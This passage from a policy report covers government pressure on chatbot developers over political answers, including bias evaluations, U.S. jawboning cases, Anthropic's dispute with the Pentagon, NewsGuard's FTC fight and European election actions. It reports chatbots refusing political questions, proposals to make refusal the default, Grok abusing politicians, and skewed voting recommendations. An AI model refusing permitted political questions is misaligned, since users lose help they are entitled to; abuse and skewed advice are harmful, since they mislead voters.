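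Trump did not sign the order until July, so Meta can't have been complying with it, though it may have been responding to the change of government. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had already apologized that year for "too much censorship" while loosening the company's moderation rules, and Brookings reports that Democrats were concerned that technology companies were aligning themselves with the administration. But a company that wants customers of all political views also has a commercial reason to reduce needless refusals.

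OpenAI published its test in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (October 2025). It wrote roughly 500 prompts, some neutral and some emotionally charged, on 100 topics and scored the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting a political opinion as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. GPT-5 showed 30 percent less bias than earlier models. It stayed close to objective on neutral prompts but did worse on charged ones.

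OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of ChatGPT's answers to real users show signs of political bias. That share is low partly because the total includes every answer, even recipes and computer code. At just under that rate, a service that gave a billion answers a day would still give almost 100,000 biased ones daily.

OpenAI's stated reason is that people have to trust ChatGPT to be objective to learn from it. It describes the test as the result of a "months-long effort", which may have begun before or after Trump signed the order in July. Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) mentioned the order as background and noted that companies did not yet know how to comply. OpenAI knew about the order, because it said the day after the signing that its existing work already met the requirements. That statement could mean that the order changed nothing at OpenAI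 or that the company wanted officials to think it already agreed with them.

Anthropic's test, published in November 2025, consists of 1,350 pairs of opposed requests on 150 topics. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers for even-handedness, acknowledgment of opposing views and refusals. The two Claude models tested scored 94 and 95 percent for even-handedness, compared with 89 percent for GPT-5 and 66 percent for Llama 4.

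Anthropic used its own model as the grader, so it had GPT-5 regrade a sample of 250 prompts. The two graders disagreed most about Llama 4, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers as even-handed when one was polite and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. Llama's low score therefore depends partly on whether a tester counts an evasive answer as biased. Meta counted refusals and strong opinions, which may also help explain how it could report a more balanced model while Anthropic ranked that model well behind its rivals.

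Anthropic said its reason was to treat opposing views fairly, while admitting that "there is no agreed-upon definition of political bias", according to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025). Anthropic says it has reported bias assessments for each of its models since Claude Sonnet 3.7 in February 2025, five months before the order. The order therefore did not start the work, though pressure may have affected when Anthropic published the larger test and how much attention it gave the test.

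Brookings says both companies' tests are too opaque for outsiders to know whether a developer could game them. This criticism applies more to OpenAI, which gave little detail about how it chose its prompts and no way to repeat the test. Anthropic released its prompts and grading method, and in 2026 the researchers who retrained Qwen used those prompts to check their own results.

### Who influenced whom?

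All three companies published their results before Vought issued his guidance in December 2025, so an agency's contract demand for a neutral model cannot have led them to change their public models. A developer could still have acted early because it expected such terms.

The companies may also have influenced the government. Anthropic published its "Paired Prompts" test four weeks before Vought used paired prompts as his example of a bias test. Vought did not say where he got the idea, and other researchers had used similar methods. But if officials based a requirement on what developers already did, complying would change little for anyone.

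Researchers could check this directly by putting the same questions to the government and public editions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok on the same day, with web search off. Different answers would show that a company maintains separate behavior for the government. Matching answers would show that it does not, but not whether the company had adjusted the shared model for the government or left it unchanged. To find out, researchers would also need answers from before the government's demand, and preferably the company's internal messages about why it made a change.

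## The social-media precedent applied to chatbots, 2025 to 2026

The plaintiffs in Murthy v. Missouri lost because they could not link the removal of their own posts to anything federal officials had done. A developer pressed by officials to change its chatbot's answers would have a much easier case than those plaintiffs had, but an ordinary user might have a harder one. Courts have barely begun to decide whether a chatbot's answer counts as speech. The most relevant rulings of 2025 and 2026 came from disputes over a teenager's death, a military contract and a service that rates news sites, and none concerned an official's demand for a different political answer.

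### A removed post and an altered answer

| | A removed post | An altered chatbot answer |
|---|---|---|
| Whose speech it is | The user's, though the platform also makes a choice about carrying it | The developer's, if anyone's |
| Who is injured | The author, and people who wanted to read the post | The developer, and users who get the altered answer |
| Who can sue | An author who can tie the removal to an official | The developer; a user only with great difficulty |
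| How to show the cause | Dates of official contacts and of the removal | The developer's records and testimony, which users don't have |
| What a court could order | An end to the threats, but the platform may keep its rule | An end to the threats, after which the developer can restore the answer itself |

Someone whose social-media post is removed knows what it said and can often find out when it disappeared. A chatbot writes each answer on request, so after the developer changes the system prompt, a new user never sees what the old version would have written.

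Suppose an attorney general threatens a developer over its chatbot's ranking of presidents, and the developer tells the chatbot to decline such requests. The next day, a student asks for a ranking and the chatbot refuses. Nobody tells her about the change, and she has no earlier answer to compare with the refusal. To meet the standard that Justice Barrett applied in Murthy, she would have to show that the official pressed this developer on this subject before the change, and that the chatbot would otherwise have given her the ranking.

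The student is better placed than the Murthy plaintiffs in one respect, because she can ask again tomorrow and get the same refusal, while they had to predict that a platform would act against some future post. But an order against the attorney general would not require the developer to restore the ranking. Barrett rejected a similar claim about Facebook's rules for that reason.

Barrett also required a listener to have a specific connection to the speaker. A chatbot subscriber could argue that she has one because the chatbot writes its answer for her alone, whereas a Facebook reader might never have seen a particular post. Television viewers are already trying something similar, though they know that something is missing and a chatbot subscriber might not. Law360's *Viewers Say ABC Self-Censorship Gives Them FCC Case* describes their attempt to join ABC's lawsuit against the Federal Communications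 Commission because, they say, they lost programming and guest bookings changed. ABC argued that they had no legally protected interest in the case.

A threatened developer has few of these problems. It received the letter itself, and it has dated versions of its system prompt and employees' messages about the change. It can testify about its motives, as the Rhode Island book distributor did. It doesn't have to give in before suing, since the appeals court in Media Matters' case against Ken Paxton accepted that retaliation can injure a speaker before any enforcement. The harder problem is finding a developer willing to sue. None of the four companies that received Andrew Bailey's letters publicly challenged him.

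Publishers might sometimes sue instead. If officials pushed a developer to stop its chatbot from citing a particular newspaper, the newspaper would be in a similar position to the publishers in Bantam Books, who sued over letters to their distributor. It could compare how often the chatbot linked to its articles before and after the threat, but it would still need evidence of why the developer dropped the links.

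### What the Missouri settlement covers

The Murthy litigation ended in a consent decree, a settlement that a judge can enforce. The agreement is dated March 23, 2026, and Particle.news' *Judge Approves 10-Year Decree Curbing Federal Pressure on Social Media* reports that Judge Terry Doughty approved it. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana's *Consent Decree* restrains three federal defendants for ten years: the Surgeon General, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency.

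The officials may not threaten a social-media company with legal, regulatory or economic punishment to make it remove or demote protected speech, including by altering its algorithms. They also may not "unilaterally direct or veto" its moderation decisions. They can still give companies information and call a post wrong, as long as they don't attach a threat. These restrictions are much narrower than Doughty's 2023 injunction, which also barred officials from "urging" removal.

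The injunction protects only the plaintiffs' own posts on Facebook, Instagram, X, LinkedIn and YouTube. The plaintiffs are now the states of Missouri and Louisiana and three individuals, including Jill Hines and Jim Hoft. The states' officials are protected only when they post in their official capacities. A plaintiff who suspects a violation must give the agency 15 business days to investigate and fix it. After that, the judge can only order the agency to retract the offending statement and declare it void. The injunction does not cover the FBI or the White House, whose staff sent the most aggressive messages.

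The decree doesn't mention AI and doesn't cover a chatbot's answers. Hines could invoke it if the CDC threatened X to make it bury her posts, even if an AI system ranked them, but not if the CDC threatened X to make Grok describe her group less favorably, because Grok's answer is not her post. The decree also doesn't restrict state officials, so it would not stop Missouri's attorney general, whose office signed it as a plaintiff, from sending more letters like Bailey's.

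The parties agreed that "modern technology does not alter the Government's obligation" to respect the First Amendment. A lawyer could quote that sentence in a chatbot case, but the judge cannot enforce it, and only the parties can enforce the decree.

Senator Eric Schmitt, who began the lawsuit as Missouri's attorney general, described the result far more broadly. His office wrote in the headline of *Schmitt Celebrates Historic First Amendment Victory in Landmark Missouri V. Biden Case* (2026) that the settlement "Concludes Federal Government Censored Americans' Protected Speech". The decree quotes President Trump's executive order making that accusation, but the parties agreed that the settlement is not an admission on any question of law or fact, except as it explicitly states.

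The two sides also had little left to dispute. The Trump administration was settling a complaint about the Biden administration, and two of the doctors who had sued had left the case to take posts in the federal health agencies. After the plaintiffs lost at the Supreme Court on whether the government had caused their injuries, Doughty let them seek more evidence on that question. He put the search on hold in February 2025, and the parties settled without resuming it.

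### Does the First Amendment protect a chatbot's answer?

In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the federal court in central Florida allowed a mother's lawsuit against the chatbot company Character Technologies to proceed. Her teenage son had died by suicide after conversations with a chatbot that played a character from *Game of Thrones*. The company argued that the First Amendment barred the suit. Conway replied that the company had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM [large language model] are speech."

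Conway relied on a question Barrett had raised in *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court case about state laws on social-media moderation. Barrett asked whether a human being has made an "inherently expressive choice" if a platform lets a language model decide which posts are hateful. Conway doubted that anyone makes such a choice about a chatbot's output.

Her ruling in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* was preliminary and does not bind other judges, and the case later settled. In *AI + 1A*, a paper for the technology think tank TechFreedom, Barthold (2026) complains that other judges have since treated Barrett's question as if she had answered it. The paper's examples are two 2025 decisions, *NetChoice v. Bonta* in the Ninth Circuit and a North Carolina court's ruling in a suit against TikTok. Both concerned social media, so they show that the argument is spreading but not how an appeals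 court would treat a chatbot.

Barthold argues for protection on two grounds, starting with the listener's right to receive information. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a federal requirement that addressees return a card before the post office would deliver communist propaganda, in this case the Chinese magazine *Peking Review*. The Court found that the requirement limited the addressee's own First Amendment rights. Barthold reasons that if Americans may receive propaganda from a foreign adversary, they may also receive a chatbot's answer and judge it for themselves.

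Barthold uses *Smith v. California* (1959) to answer a possible objection, that users have a right only to whatever answers the developer is still free to offer. In that case, the Supreme Court overturned a bookseller's conviction for stocking a book that a court had found obscene. If booksellers were liable for every book on their shelves, they would stock fewer books, and the public would lose access to lawful ones. Officials who frighten a developer into caution could restrict what its users read in the same way.

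The argument's weak point is that people wrote *Peking Review* and the books in Smith's shop. Barthold acknowledges that the Supreme Court has sometimes described the right to hear as the counterpart of someone else's right to speak. If a chatbot's answer has no speaker, a judge who takes that view could conclude that users have no right to receive it. Even a judge who accepts the right might hold that an individual user lacks standing under Murthy. The argument is probably most useful to a developer, which could raise its users' interests in its own lawsuit as Smith raised his customers'.

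Barthold's second ground is editorial control. In *Moody*, a majority of the justices agreed that a platform expresses itself when it decides which posts to show, label or block. Barthold thinks a developer does the same when it selects training data, sets goals for post-training and writes rules about what a model should refuse. People blamed Google for Gemini's historical pictures in 2024 because they understood that Google controlled these choices. Barthold concedes that this part of *Moody* was not strictly necessary to the result, although the majority meant it to guide lower courts.

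John Ehrett and Brad Littlejohn argue in *The Post-human First Amendment* that free speech is a natural right of human beings, and that courts should stop extending it to AI companies and other business corporations. Barthold disputes their essay. Their proposal would be a drastic change, since many newspapers and broadcasters are also corporations.

A narrower objection, that a chatbot's answer may not express its developer's views, is harder to rebut. A newspaper editor can read an article before printing it, but no one at a developer reads most of a chatbot's answers, and the company may disown one as soon as it becomes public. Google did not defend its model Gemma's false accusation against Senator Blackburn as an opinion it wanted to express. If an official had demanded only that Google stop that accusation, it is hard to see which of Google's views the demand would have suppressed.

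That objection is strongest for answers nobody intended and much weaker when officials target a developer's deliberate choices, which they usually have to do to change how a model responds. A developer that writes "do not rank political figures" in a system prompt has made a human choice. If the developer adds or removes that line because an official threatened the company, the official has controlled that choice, even though no employee wrote the resulting answers. So in a jawboning case, a developer should often be able to point to the human choice Barrett asked about, whatever the right result was in *Garcia*.

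Some judges may still hesitate to protect chatbot answers because doing so could make it harder to hold companies responsible for harm. Barthold thinks most current proposals to regulate outputs, including bans on AI companions for minors, would fail. But courts already allow fraud and defamation claims against publishers whose work the First Amendment protects, so they can let some lawsuits proceed without denying protection to every answer. Winning this argument would also weaken developers' position in defamation cases, because a company that claims its chatbot's answers as its own editorial expression will find it harder to argue that a defamatory answer is nobody's statement.

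Denying chatbot answers protection as speech would have worse consequences. Barthold imagines a president requiring language models to agree that the 2020 election was stolen. Without that protection, officials could impose such a rule by law and would have much less need for letters and hints.

### Anthropic and the question of motive

A developer can also sue the government for punishing it over what its executives say, which avoids the question of whether its model's answers are speech. Anthropic did this in 2026 after the government stopped doing business with it. The dispute was about limits on the military's use of Claude, not Claude's political answers, but it led to two rulings on how a company can prove that the government used procurement to retaliate against it.

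The Defense Department wanted a contract allowing "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the refusal publicly on February 26. The next day Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company, and the department formally designated it a supply-chain risk.

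Anthropic sued in California and in Washington, D.C., because two different statutes covered the department's actions. In March, the California judge temporarily blocked the measures, writing that they appeared to be "classic First Amendment retaliation" (Michigan Public, *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban*, 2026). On August 27, she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims.

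The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) applied a standard test. Anthropic had to show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government could still win by proving that it would have done the same without the speech.

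The judge concluded that officials were punishing Anthropic's public criticism and not merely its bargaining position, and she found unusually direct evidence of that motive. Hegseth attacked the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric" in his announcement, and officials justified the designation in an internal memo partly by citing its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government had used Claude under the disputed restrictions for two years, and Anthropic had passed a security vetting in that time. The private negotiations had stayed polite, and the department kept seeking a deal even after the punishment.

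She also declined to apply the more lenient test from Keen Umbehr's trash-hauling case, which courts use when the government ends a contractor's work. The government had gone far beyond ending a contract by barring Anthropic from all federal work and telling other companies to shun it. She thought Anthropic would have won under the lenient test anyway. But she accepted that the department may choose any AI vendor it likes, so the ruling offers little help to a developer that an agency quietly declines to hire.

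At a hearing, the judge asked whether the government could end a contract solely to stop a company from criticizing the president. The government's lawyer was "reticent to offer" a yes or no. The judge wrote in her ruling that existing law already forbids doing so.

The federal appeals court in Washington reached a different result on September 25, voting two to one in its review of a separate exclusion under a 2018 supply-chain security law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as agreeing that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety. But the majority found that the department had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term, not for its advocacy. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented on how to read the statute, warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the department's demands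 or risk the same designation.

Both rulings can stand because they concern different measures and different laws, and the appeals court had "no quarrel" with the California judge's reading of the statute she applied. But the judges disagreed about which motive mattered in essentially the same dispute. Anthropic had refused a term and publicly criticized it at almost the same time, so one court could attribute the government's reaction to the refusal and the other to the criticism. I think the California judge's account is more convincing for the government-wide ban, because agencies with no military role had no stake in the disputed term.

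If a president announced that agencies were dropping a chatbot developer because of its public statements, the developer could rely on the California ruling. If the developer had instead refused a contract term on political neutrality, the government could cite the Washington ruling and say it dropped the developer because of that refusal. The developer would then have to argue that the term itself was an attempt to control its speech outside the contract. Neither court decided whether punishing a company for its model's answers is unconstitutional, and the California judge expressly left Anthropic's claims of viewpoint discrimination undecided.

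The Washington ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar Claude's use in defense work, according to *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026). On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November. Bot Mutiny, citing WIRED, reports that both rulings could face years of appeals.

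### NewsGuard and the cost of an investigation

NewsGuard's dispute with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is closer to the argument over chatbots' political answers, because the regulator objects to the company's ratings of news sites. In November 2024, before he became the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson accused NewsGuard of leading "collusive ad-boycotts" to censor conservative and independent media.

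In May 2025 the FTC sent NewsGuard a civil investigative demand for records of its ratings, methods and communications, going back to 2018. NewsGuard handed over more than 41,000 pages before suing in February 2026, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings*. The FTC had also put pressure on NewsGuard's customers. It approved the merger of the advertising groups Omnicom and Interpublic on terms that effectively stopped Omnicom from using NewsGuard.

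In April 2026 the FTC settled with three more advertising companies, Dentsu, WPP and Publicis. The settlement bars them from steering advertisers' money based on views about the accuracy of news reporting unless an advertiser explicitly asks. The FTC then withdrew its demand to NewsGuard, saying it no longer needed the records. R Street Institute's *A First Amendment Win* treats the withdrawal as a victory and argues that the demand clearly met the Vullo test for a coercive threat. NewsGuard told the court that the settlement had made its position worse. NewsGuard's view is more persuasive, because withdrawing the demand does not bring back customers.

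Judge Dabney Friedrich denied NewsGuard a preliminary injunction because it had not shown irreparable harm, though she left it free to ask again. NewsGuard appealed. MLex's *NewsGuard tells US appeals court FTC seeks to restrict speech through probe* (2026) reported in June that the company argues the investigation restricts its speech by imposing a financial burden. Appeals judges later asked its lawyer what harm the investigation and the merger settlement had caused, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*. No decision on the appeal has been reported.

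Other targets of the FTC have had more success in court. Media Matters won an injunction against a similar demand in August 2025, and an appeals court kept the injunction in place that October, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker (2025). In May 2026, another judge paused investigations of two medical groups that support gender-affirming care, finding that both groups were likely to prove retaliation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judge Pauses FTC Probe into Transgender Health Provider Groups* (2026).

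Developers may also now be able to sue earlier. In spring 2026 the Supreme Court ruled for First Choice, a New Jersey pregnancy center that had challenged a state subpoena. Media Matters argues that the decision lets a court block an FTC demand before the agency tries to enforce it (Dreid 2026, *Media Matters Says Justices' New Ruling Secures Its FTC Win*). If that is right, a developer that received a demand about its chatbot's politics could sue before any enforcement action.

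Suing early would not protect a chatbot developer from NewsGuard's other problem, because the FTC could impose conditions on the phone makers or software companies that distribute the chatbot instead of on the developer. The FTC could also demand records, collect thousands of pages and withdraw the demand before a judge ruled on the agency's motive.

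## Europe: regulators and political answers, 2024 to 2026

The European Commission, the executive body of the European Union (EU), can require large online services to explain how they limit risks to elections and can fine them if they refuse. No American agency has this power, which the Commission holds under the Digital Services Act (DSA), an EU law on online platforms. But European officials have also tried to influence chatbots' political answers through public warnings, private talks and a threat to ban a platform, none of which were binding.

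### The Commission's questions about elections

The DSA places its heaviest duties on services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, which must assess the risks they create for society, including risks to public debate and elections, and take reasonable steps to reduce them. On March 14, 2024, less than three months before the European Parliament elections, the Commission asked eight of these services (Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok, YouTube, X, Bing and Google Search) how they were handling generative AI. Out-Law's *Gen-AI risk management under Digital Services Act scrutiny* reports that they had until April 5 to answer the questions about elections and until April 26 to answer the rest. The Commission wanted internal documents on how the companies had assessed and reduced the risks, according to The Republic's *Europe asks Google, Facebook, TikTok and other platforms*.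 Its concerns included false statements by AI systems and automated manipulation that could mislead voters.

Under the DSA, the European Commission can send a company a simple request for information, which the company may decline to answer, or a binding one, which it must answer. The Commission can also fine a company for a misleading reply to a simple request. Microsoft received both kinds about Bing, which included the Copilot chatbot. The Commission's *Commission compels Microsoft to provide information under the Digital Services Act* (2024) announced on May 17 that Microsoft's first reply had left out internal documents and data, and that the company had until May 27 to supply them. If it missed that deadline, the Commission could fine it up to 1 percent of its annual worldwide turnover, then charge up to 5 percent of its average daily turnover for each day until it complied. Microsoft's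 revenue in its previous financial year was about $212 billion, so the first fine could have reached about $2.1 billion.

The Commission also published its reasons. It suspected that Bing had broken its duties to assess and reduce risks, and it named the articles of the law. It stressed that the request did not prejudge its next steps. It could have punished the suspected breach itself only after a formal finding against the company, with a fine of up to 6 percent of worldwide turnover. A company can challenge both a binding request and a final decision in the EU's courts.

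None of this specified how Microsoft's Copilot should answer a question. The Commission came closer to doing so in its election guidelines, published on March 26, 2024. These are only "best practices", but a very large platform that departs from them has to show that its own measures work equally well, according to the Dutch research institute Rathenau Instituut (2025). Following the guidelines is therefore legally safer for a company, though not required.

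Some companies limited what their chatbots would say about elections, but it is unclear whether they did so because of the Commission's requests. Google had announced in December 2023, three months before the requests, that it would restrict the election questions its chatbot answered. In October 2025, the Dutch broadcaster BNR asked several chatbots for voting advice. Copilot declined, replying that it could not express a preference, while ChatGPT recommended the centrist party D66 (IO+'s *AI knows who you should vote for*). Copilot's refusal fits the Commission's concerns, but it had also refused to rank American presidents for a conservative group that June, so Microsoft may prefer to keep it out of politics everywhere.

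ChatGPT made the kind of mistake that worried the Commission, although it was not among the eight services. The Reuters Institute's *How AI chatbots responded to basic questions about the 2024 European elections* (2024) reports that researchers asked ChatGPT shortly before the June 2024 vote how many members the new European Parliament would have. ChatGPT gave the right number, 720, in French and Spanish, but the old number, 705, in Italian and German. It appeared not to have searched the web for either wrong answer.

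### The Dutch test of voting advice

The Dutch data protection authority, which also coordinates the country's oversight of AI, made the most detailed official complaint in Europe about chatbots' political answers, but it could not order anyone to fix them. After running a test, it warned voters on October 21, 2025, eight days before the Dutch general election, not to ask chatbots which party to support.

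The test used two established Dutch websites, StemWijzer and Kieskompas, which ask voters about political statements and show which parties agree with them. The authority used the statements to build profiles of imaginary voters, each matching the positions of one party. *Fact check* (Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, 2025) reports that the authority gave 200 profiles for each party in parliament to ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Le Chat, from the French company Mistral. It asked each chatbot for its top three parties and checked whether the advice fitted the profile.

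The four chatbots put either the far-right Freedom Party (PVV) or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA first in more than 56 percent of cases, and one of them did so in more than 80 percent, according to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' press release *AP warns* (2025). DutchNews.nl's *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) puts the PVV's share at about 30 percent and GroenLinks-PvdA's at 25 percent. Fifteen parties held seats at the time, according to Reuters' *Dutch watchdog warns voters against using AI chatbots ahead of election* (2025), so with the same number of profiles for each party, accurate advice would have put these two first about 13 percent of the time.

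The chatbots almost never put some parties first, including the Christian Democrats and the farmers' party BBB, even when a profile matched their views exactly. The authority called this a "vacuum cleaner effect", in which one party on each side draws voters away from similar parties. Joost van der Burgt, who managed the project, suggested that a model predicting likely text defaults to a prominent party as a safe choice and distinguishes poorly between parties with similar programs. That explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the chatbots also surprisingly often recommended JA21, a young right-wing party with much less press coverage.

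This was a far better test than the single prompt behind Missouri's letters about presidents. The authority asked thousands of questions, compared the answers with a stated benchmark and published its method. It said the distortion came from how chatbots work and did not accuse any company of favoring a party. It is hard to defend a chatbot that is given a party's own platform and still recommends a rival, even though the benchmark involves judgment. Someone has to choose the statements and weight them, and a voter who cares mainly about housing might reasonably reject the closest overall match.

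The authority told voters not to rely on chatbots for voting advice and called on the companies to prevent such use. Van der Burgt wanted chatbots to refuse requests for voting advice as they refuse to help with improvised weapons. A broad refusal would stop the bad recommendations but could also deprive voters of useful help. Jianlong Zhu, a researcher at Saarland University, told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that people without a university education were more likely to enjoy using a chatbot to explain political terms and to feel better informed afterwards. Zhu suggested that users ask about parties without asking for a recommendation. For the February 2025 election, a German team built Wahl.Chat, a narrower chatbot along those lines. It draws on party manifestos, attributes each claim to the party and flags questions that a manifesto doesn't address.

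In February, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland* (2026) reported that providers had earlier said they were taking steps to stop their chatbots from giving voting advice, but that these steps often failed. The authority repeated its call for effective measures and tested chatbots again before the municipal elections of March 2026. *The Blind Spot in the Booth*, a blog post from the software company Beeble, reports that fewer than 1 percent of the recommendations from five chatbots named a specific local party. In April, the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) likewise reported that chatbots favored certain Danish parties and advised against using them to choose a vote.

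### Talks instead of orders

In a letter to parliament, *Verzamelbrief verkiezingen* (2026), Dutch interior minister Heerma wrote that his ministry had met with Anthropic and OpenAI about their responsibility to protect public debate and elections, and would stay in contact about reliable information on voting. An internal memo from *Beantwoording Kamervragen Bikker (ChristenUnie) over het bericht dat AI-gegenereerde stemhulpen kiezers misleiden* (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, 2026) confirms that the ministry began talking to the large chatbot providers because of the October test.

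Mirjam Bikker, a member of the Dutch parliament, asked interior minister Pieter Heerma whether he could hold AI voting aids liable, have them changed or shut them down. He replied that no Dutch body had the power to act against them, and that the ministry was relying partly on "dialogue" with their makers because national law gave the government too little control over chatbots used this way (Bikker and Heerma (2026), in *Vragen van het lid Bikker (ChristenUnie) aan de Minister van Binnenlandse Zaken*). He also wrote that the state had so far stayed out of voting aids because it must be neutral in election debates, but that he was considering whether it should now take a role. If neutrality is a reason for the state not to influence a voting website, it is also a reason for the minister to be careful when he discusses voting advice with OpenAI.

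Bikker's questions were about local voting aids, mainly keus.nl, a site built on Anthropic's Claude. Local media had reported that such tools recommended parties that didn't exist. By the time Heerma's officials drafted his answers, keus.nl's creator had taken it offline, calling it an interesting experiment with too many flaws. No regulator had ordered the removal. Press coverage and local politicians' complaints about real flaws are enough to explain it.

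The ministry has a more transparent arrangement with social-media companies. X, Meta, TikTok, Google and Snapchat have voluntarily agreed to prioritize its reports of posts that threaten the running of an election. The companies judge each post by their own rules, and the ministry cannot make them remove anything. It doesn't report posts about other subjects, such as campaign promises. It made two reports for the October 2025 election, one to X and one to Meta, and afterwards gave parliament a list of the reports and the platforms' responses. Much of what the public knows about similar reports by American officials came out only through the lawsuit that became Murthy v. Missouri. Heerma has given parliament no comparable record of what his ministry asked OpenAI or Anthropic to do.

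The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act may eventually replace some of this dialogue with legal duties. It treats AI systems meant to influence how people vote as "high risk", which brings requirements on accuracy and consistency. A dedicated voting aid such as keus.nl fits that category fairly well. A general chatbot is a harder case, because its developer did not build it to give voting advice and may forbid that use. The act has separate rules for developers of general-purpose models, and Bertuzzi (2025) argued in *OpenAI, xAI, Mistral get a shot across the bows* that the Dutch findings could expose those three companies to scrutiny under those rules. The Dutch authority had shared its results with the Commission, but no penalty based on them has become public.

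### Poland's complaint about Grok

In early July 2025, around the time of its "MechaHitler" posts, Grok repeatedly insulted Polish politicians on X. According to Notes from Poland, it called Prime Minister Donald Tusk a "traitor", an "EU puppet-master" and cruder names, and made offensive remarks about his wife. Some posts concerned Tusk's support for recounting votes in the recent presidential election (Brussels Signal's *Polish minister ponders X ban after expletive-ridden posts by Musk’s Grok chatbot* (2025)).

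On July 9 Krzysztof Gawkowski, Tusk's deputy and digital affairs minister, wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible for technology. He asked the Commission to investigate a possible breach of the DSA and take "all necessary measures" to prevent further violations of Europeans' fundamental rights, according to Agence Europe's *Poland officially asks EU to use DSA to investigate anti-Semitic posts*. PAP's *Polish deputy PM outraged by tweets published by Musk's AI model* reported that he warned the same day that Poland could ban X.

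The letter and the threat of a ban were very different kinds of pressure. Gawkowski's letter to Virkkunen put the complaint before the European Commission, which would have to identify a breach of the law, hear X's defense and justify any fine in court. The Commission already had a formal DSA investigation of X open and had earlier asked X, as part of it, how it was reducing the risks of generative AI to elections. The threat of a ban involved none of these steps. It resembles the Indian minister's attack on Gemini's answer about Narendra Modi because it came from a senior member of the government whose leader Grok had insulted.

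Gawkowski's complaint also covered two kinds of speech that the law treats differently. Several European countries punish speech like Grok's praise of Hitler. Calling a prime minister a traitor is abusive but also a common political opinion, and European courts give people wide latitude to insult politicians. Few people would have objected if X had responded by making Grok polite about everyone, but if X had made Grok avoid criticizing Tusk's position on the recount, a government would have used a complaint about abuse to suppress a viewpoint.

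Grok's account announced the removal of "inappropriate" posts on July 8, the day before Poland's letter, after complaints from users and the Anti-Defamation League, an American group that fights antisemitism (Reuters' *Poland to report Musk's chatbot Grok to EU for offensive comments* (2025)). The letter therefore did not cause the first correction. No Commission decision on the insults to Polish politicians has become public, and Poland did not ban X.

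### Is pressure more accountable under a statute?

| Action | Legal basis | Published reasons | How a company could contest it | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission's binding request to Bing | DSA | Suspected breach, articles of the law, deadline and penalties | EU courts | Accuracy and manipulation |
| Dutch authority's warning | None that binds companies | Full study and method | No order to appeal; a company can dispute the findings | Accuracy |
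| Dutch ministry's talks with OpenAI and Anthropic | None | A few sentences to parliament | No order to appeal | Accuracy |
| Poland's complaint about Grok | DSA, which the Commission would have to apply | Letter and public statements | EU courts, if the Commission acted | Abuse, partly viewpoint |
| Missouri's letters on presidents | Consumer-protection law, cited in a voluntary request | Letters and press release | US courts, though a voluntary letter is hard to challenge | Viewpoint |

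Supporters of the European approach can point to the Commission's request to Bing, because Microsoft knew which duty it was suspected of breaking, what it had to hand over and the maximum penalty for refusing. Andrew Bailey's letter to Microsoft also cited a law, but that law has no provisions on elections or political balance.

A statute can also let the public enforce it in court. In 2025 the digital-rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta in a Dutch court for making it too hard to choose a feed that doesn't rely on profiling. The judge found that Meta had broken the DSA and ordered it to fix the problem or pay up to €5 million. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens explains that Dutch regulators could not have brought the case because Meta is based in Ireland, so enforcement belonged to the Irish regulator and the Commission. The Murthy plaintiffs would have wanted such a ruling, but it helps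 only people who want a company to obey the statute. A user whose chatbot stopped discussing elections because its maker wanted to please the Commission would still have no official decision to challenge.

Critics of the DSA focus on how broad its duties are. The law doesn't define what harms public debate, and the Commission writes the guidelines, investigates companies and sets the fines. A company may therefore treat a friendly suggestion from the Commission much as New York's insurers treated Maria Vullo's. The easiest way to reduce the risk is to have its chatbot refuse political questions, since a refusal can't contain a false date or favor a party. Jim Jordan's committee in the US House goes further and describes European regulation as a campaign to censor American speech, but neither the request to Bing nor the Dutch test singled out a political view for removal.

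The critics are right that broad duties encourage caution, and the guidelines show how advice can become hard to ignore. But the Dutch ministry turned to private talks because it had too little law to rely on. Its concern about voting advice was much better founded than Bailey's about the ranking of presidents. However, people outside the meetings cannot judge whether the ministry's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic were threats, as they can with Bailey's public letter to Microsoft.

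## What repeated audits have measured, 2023 to 2026

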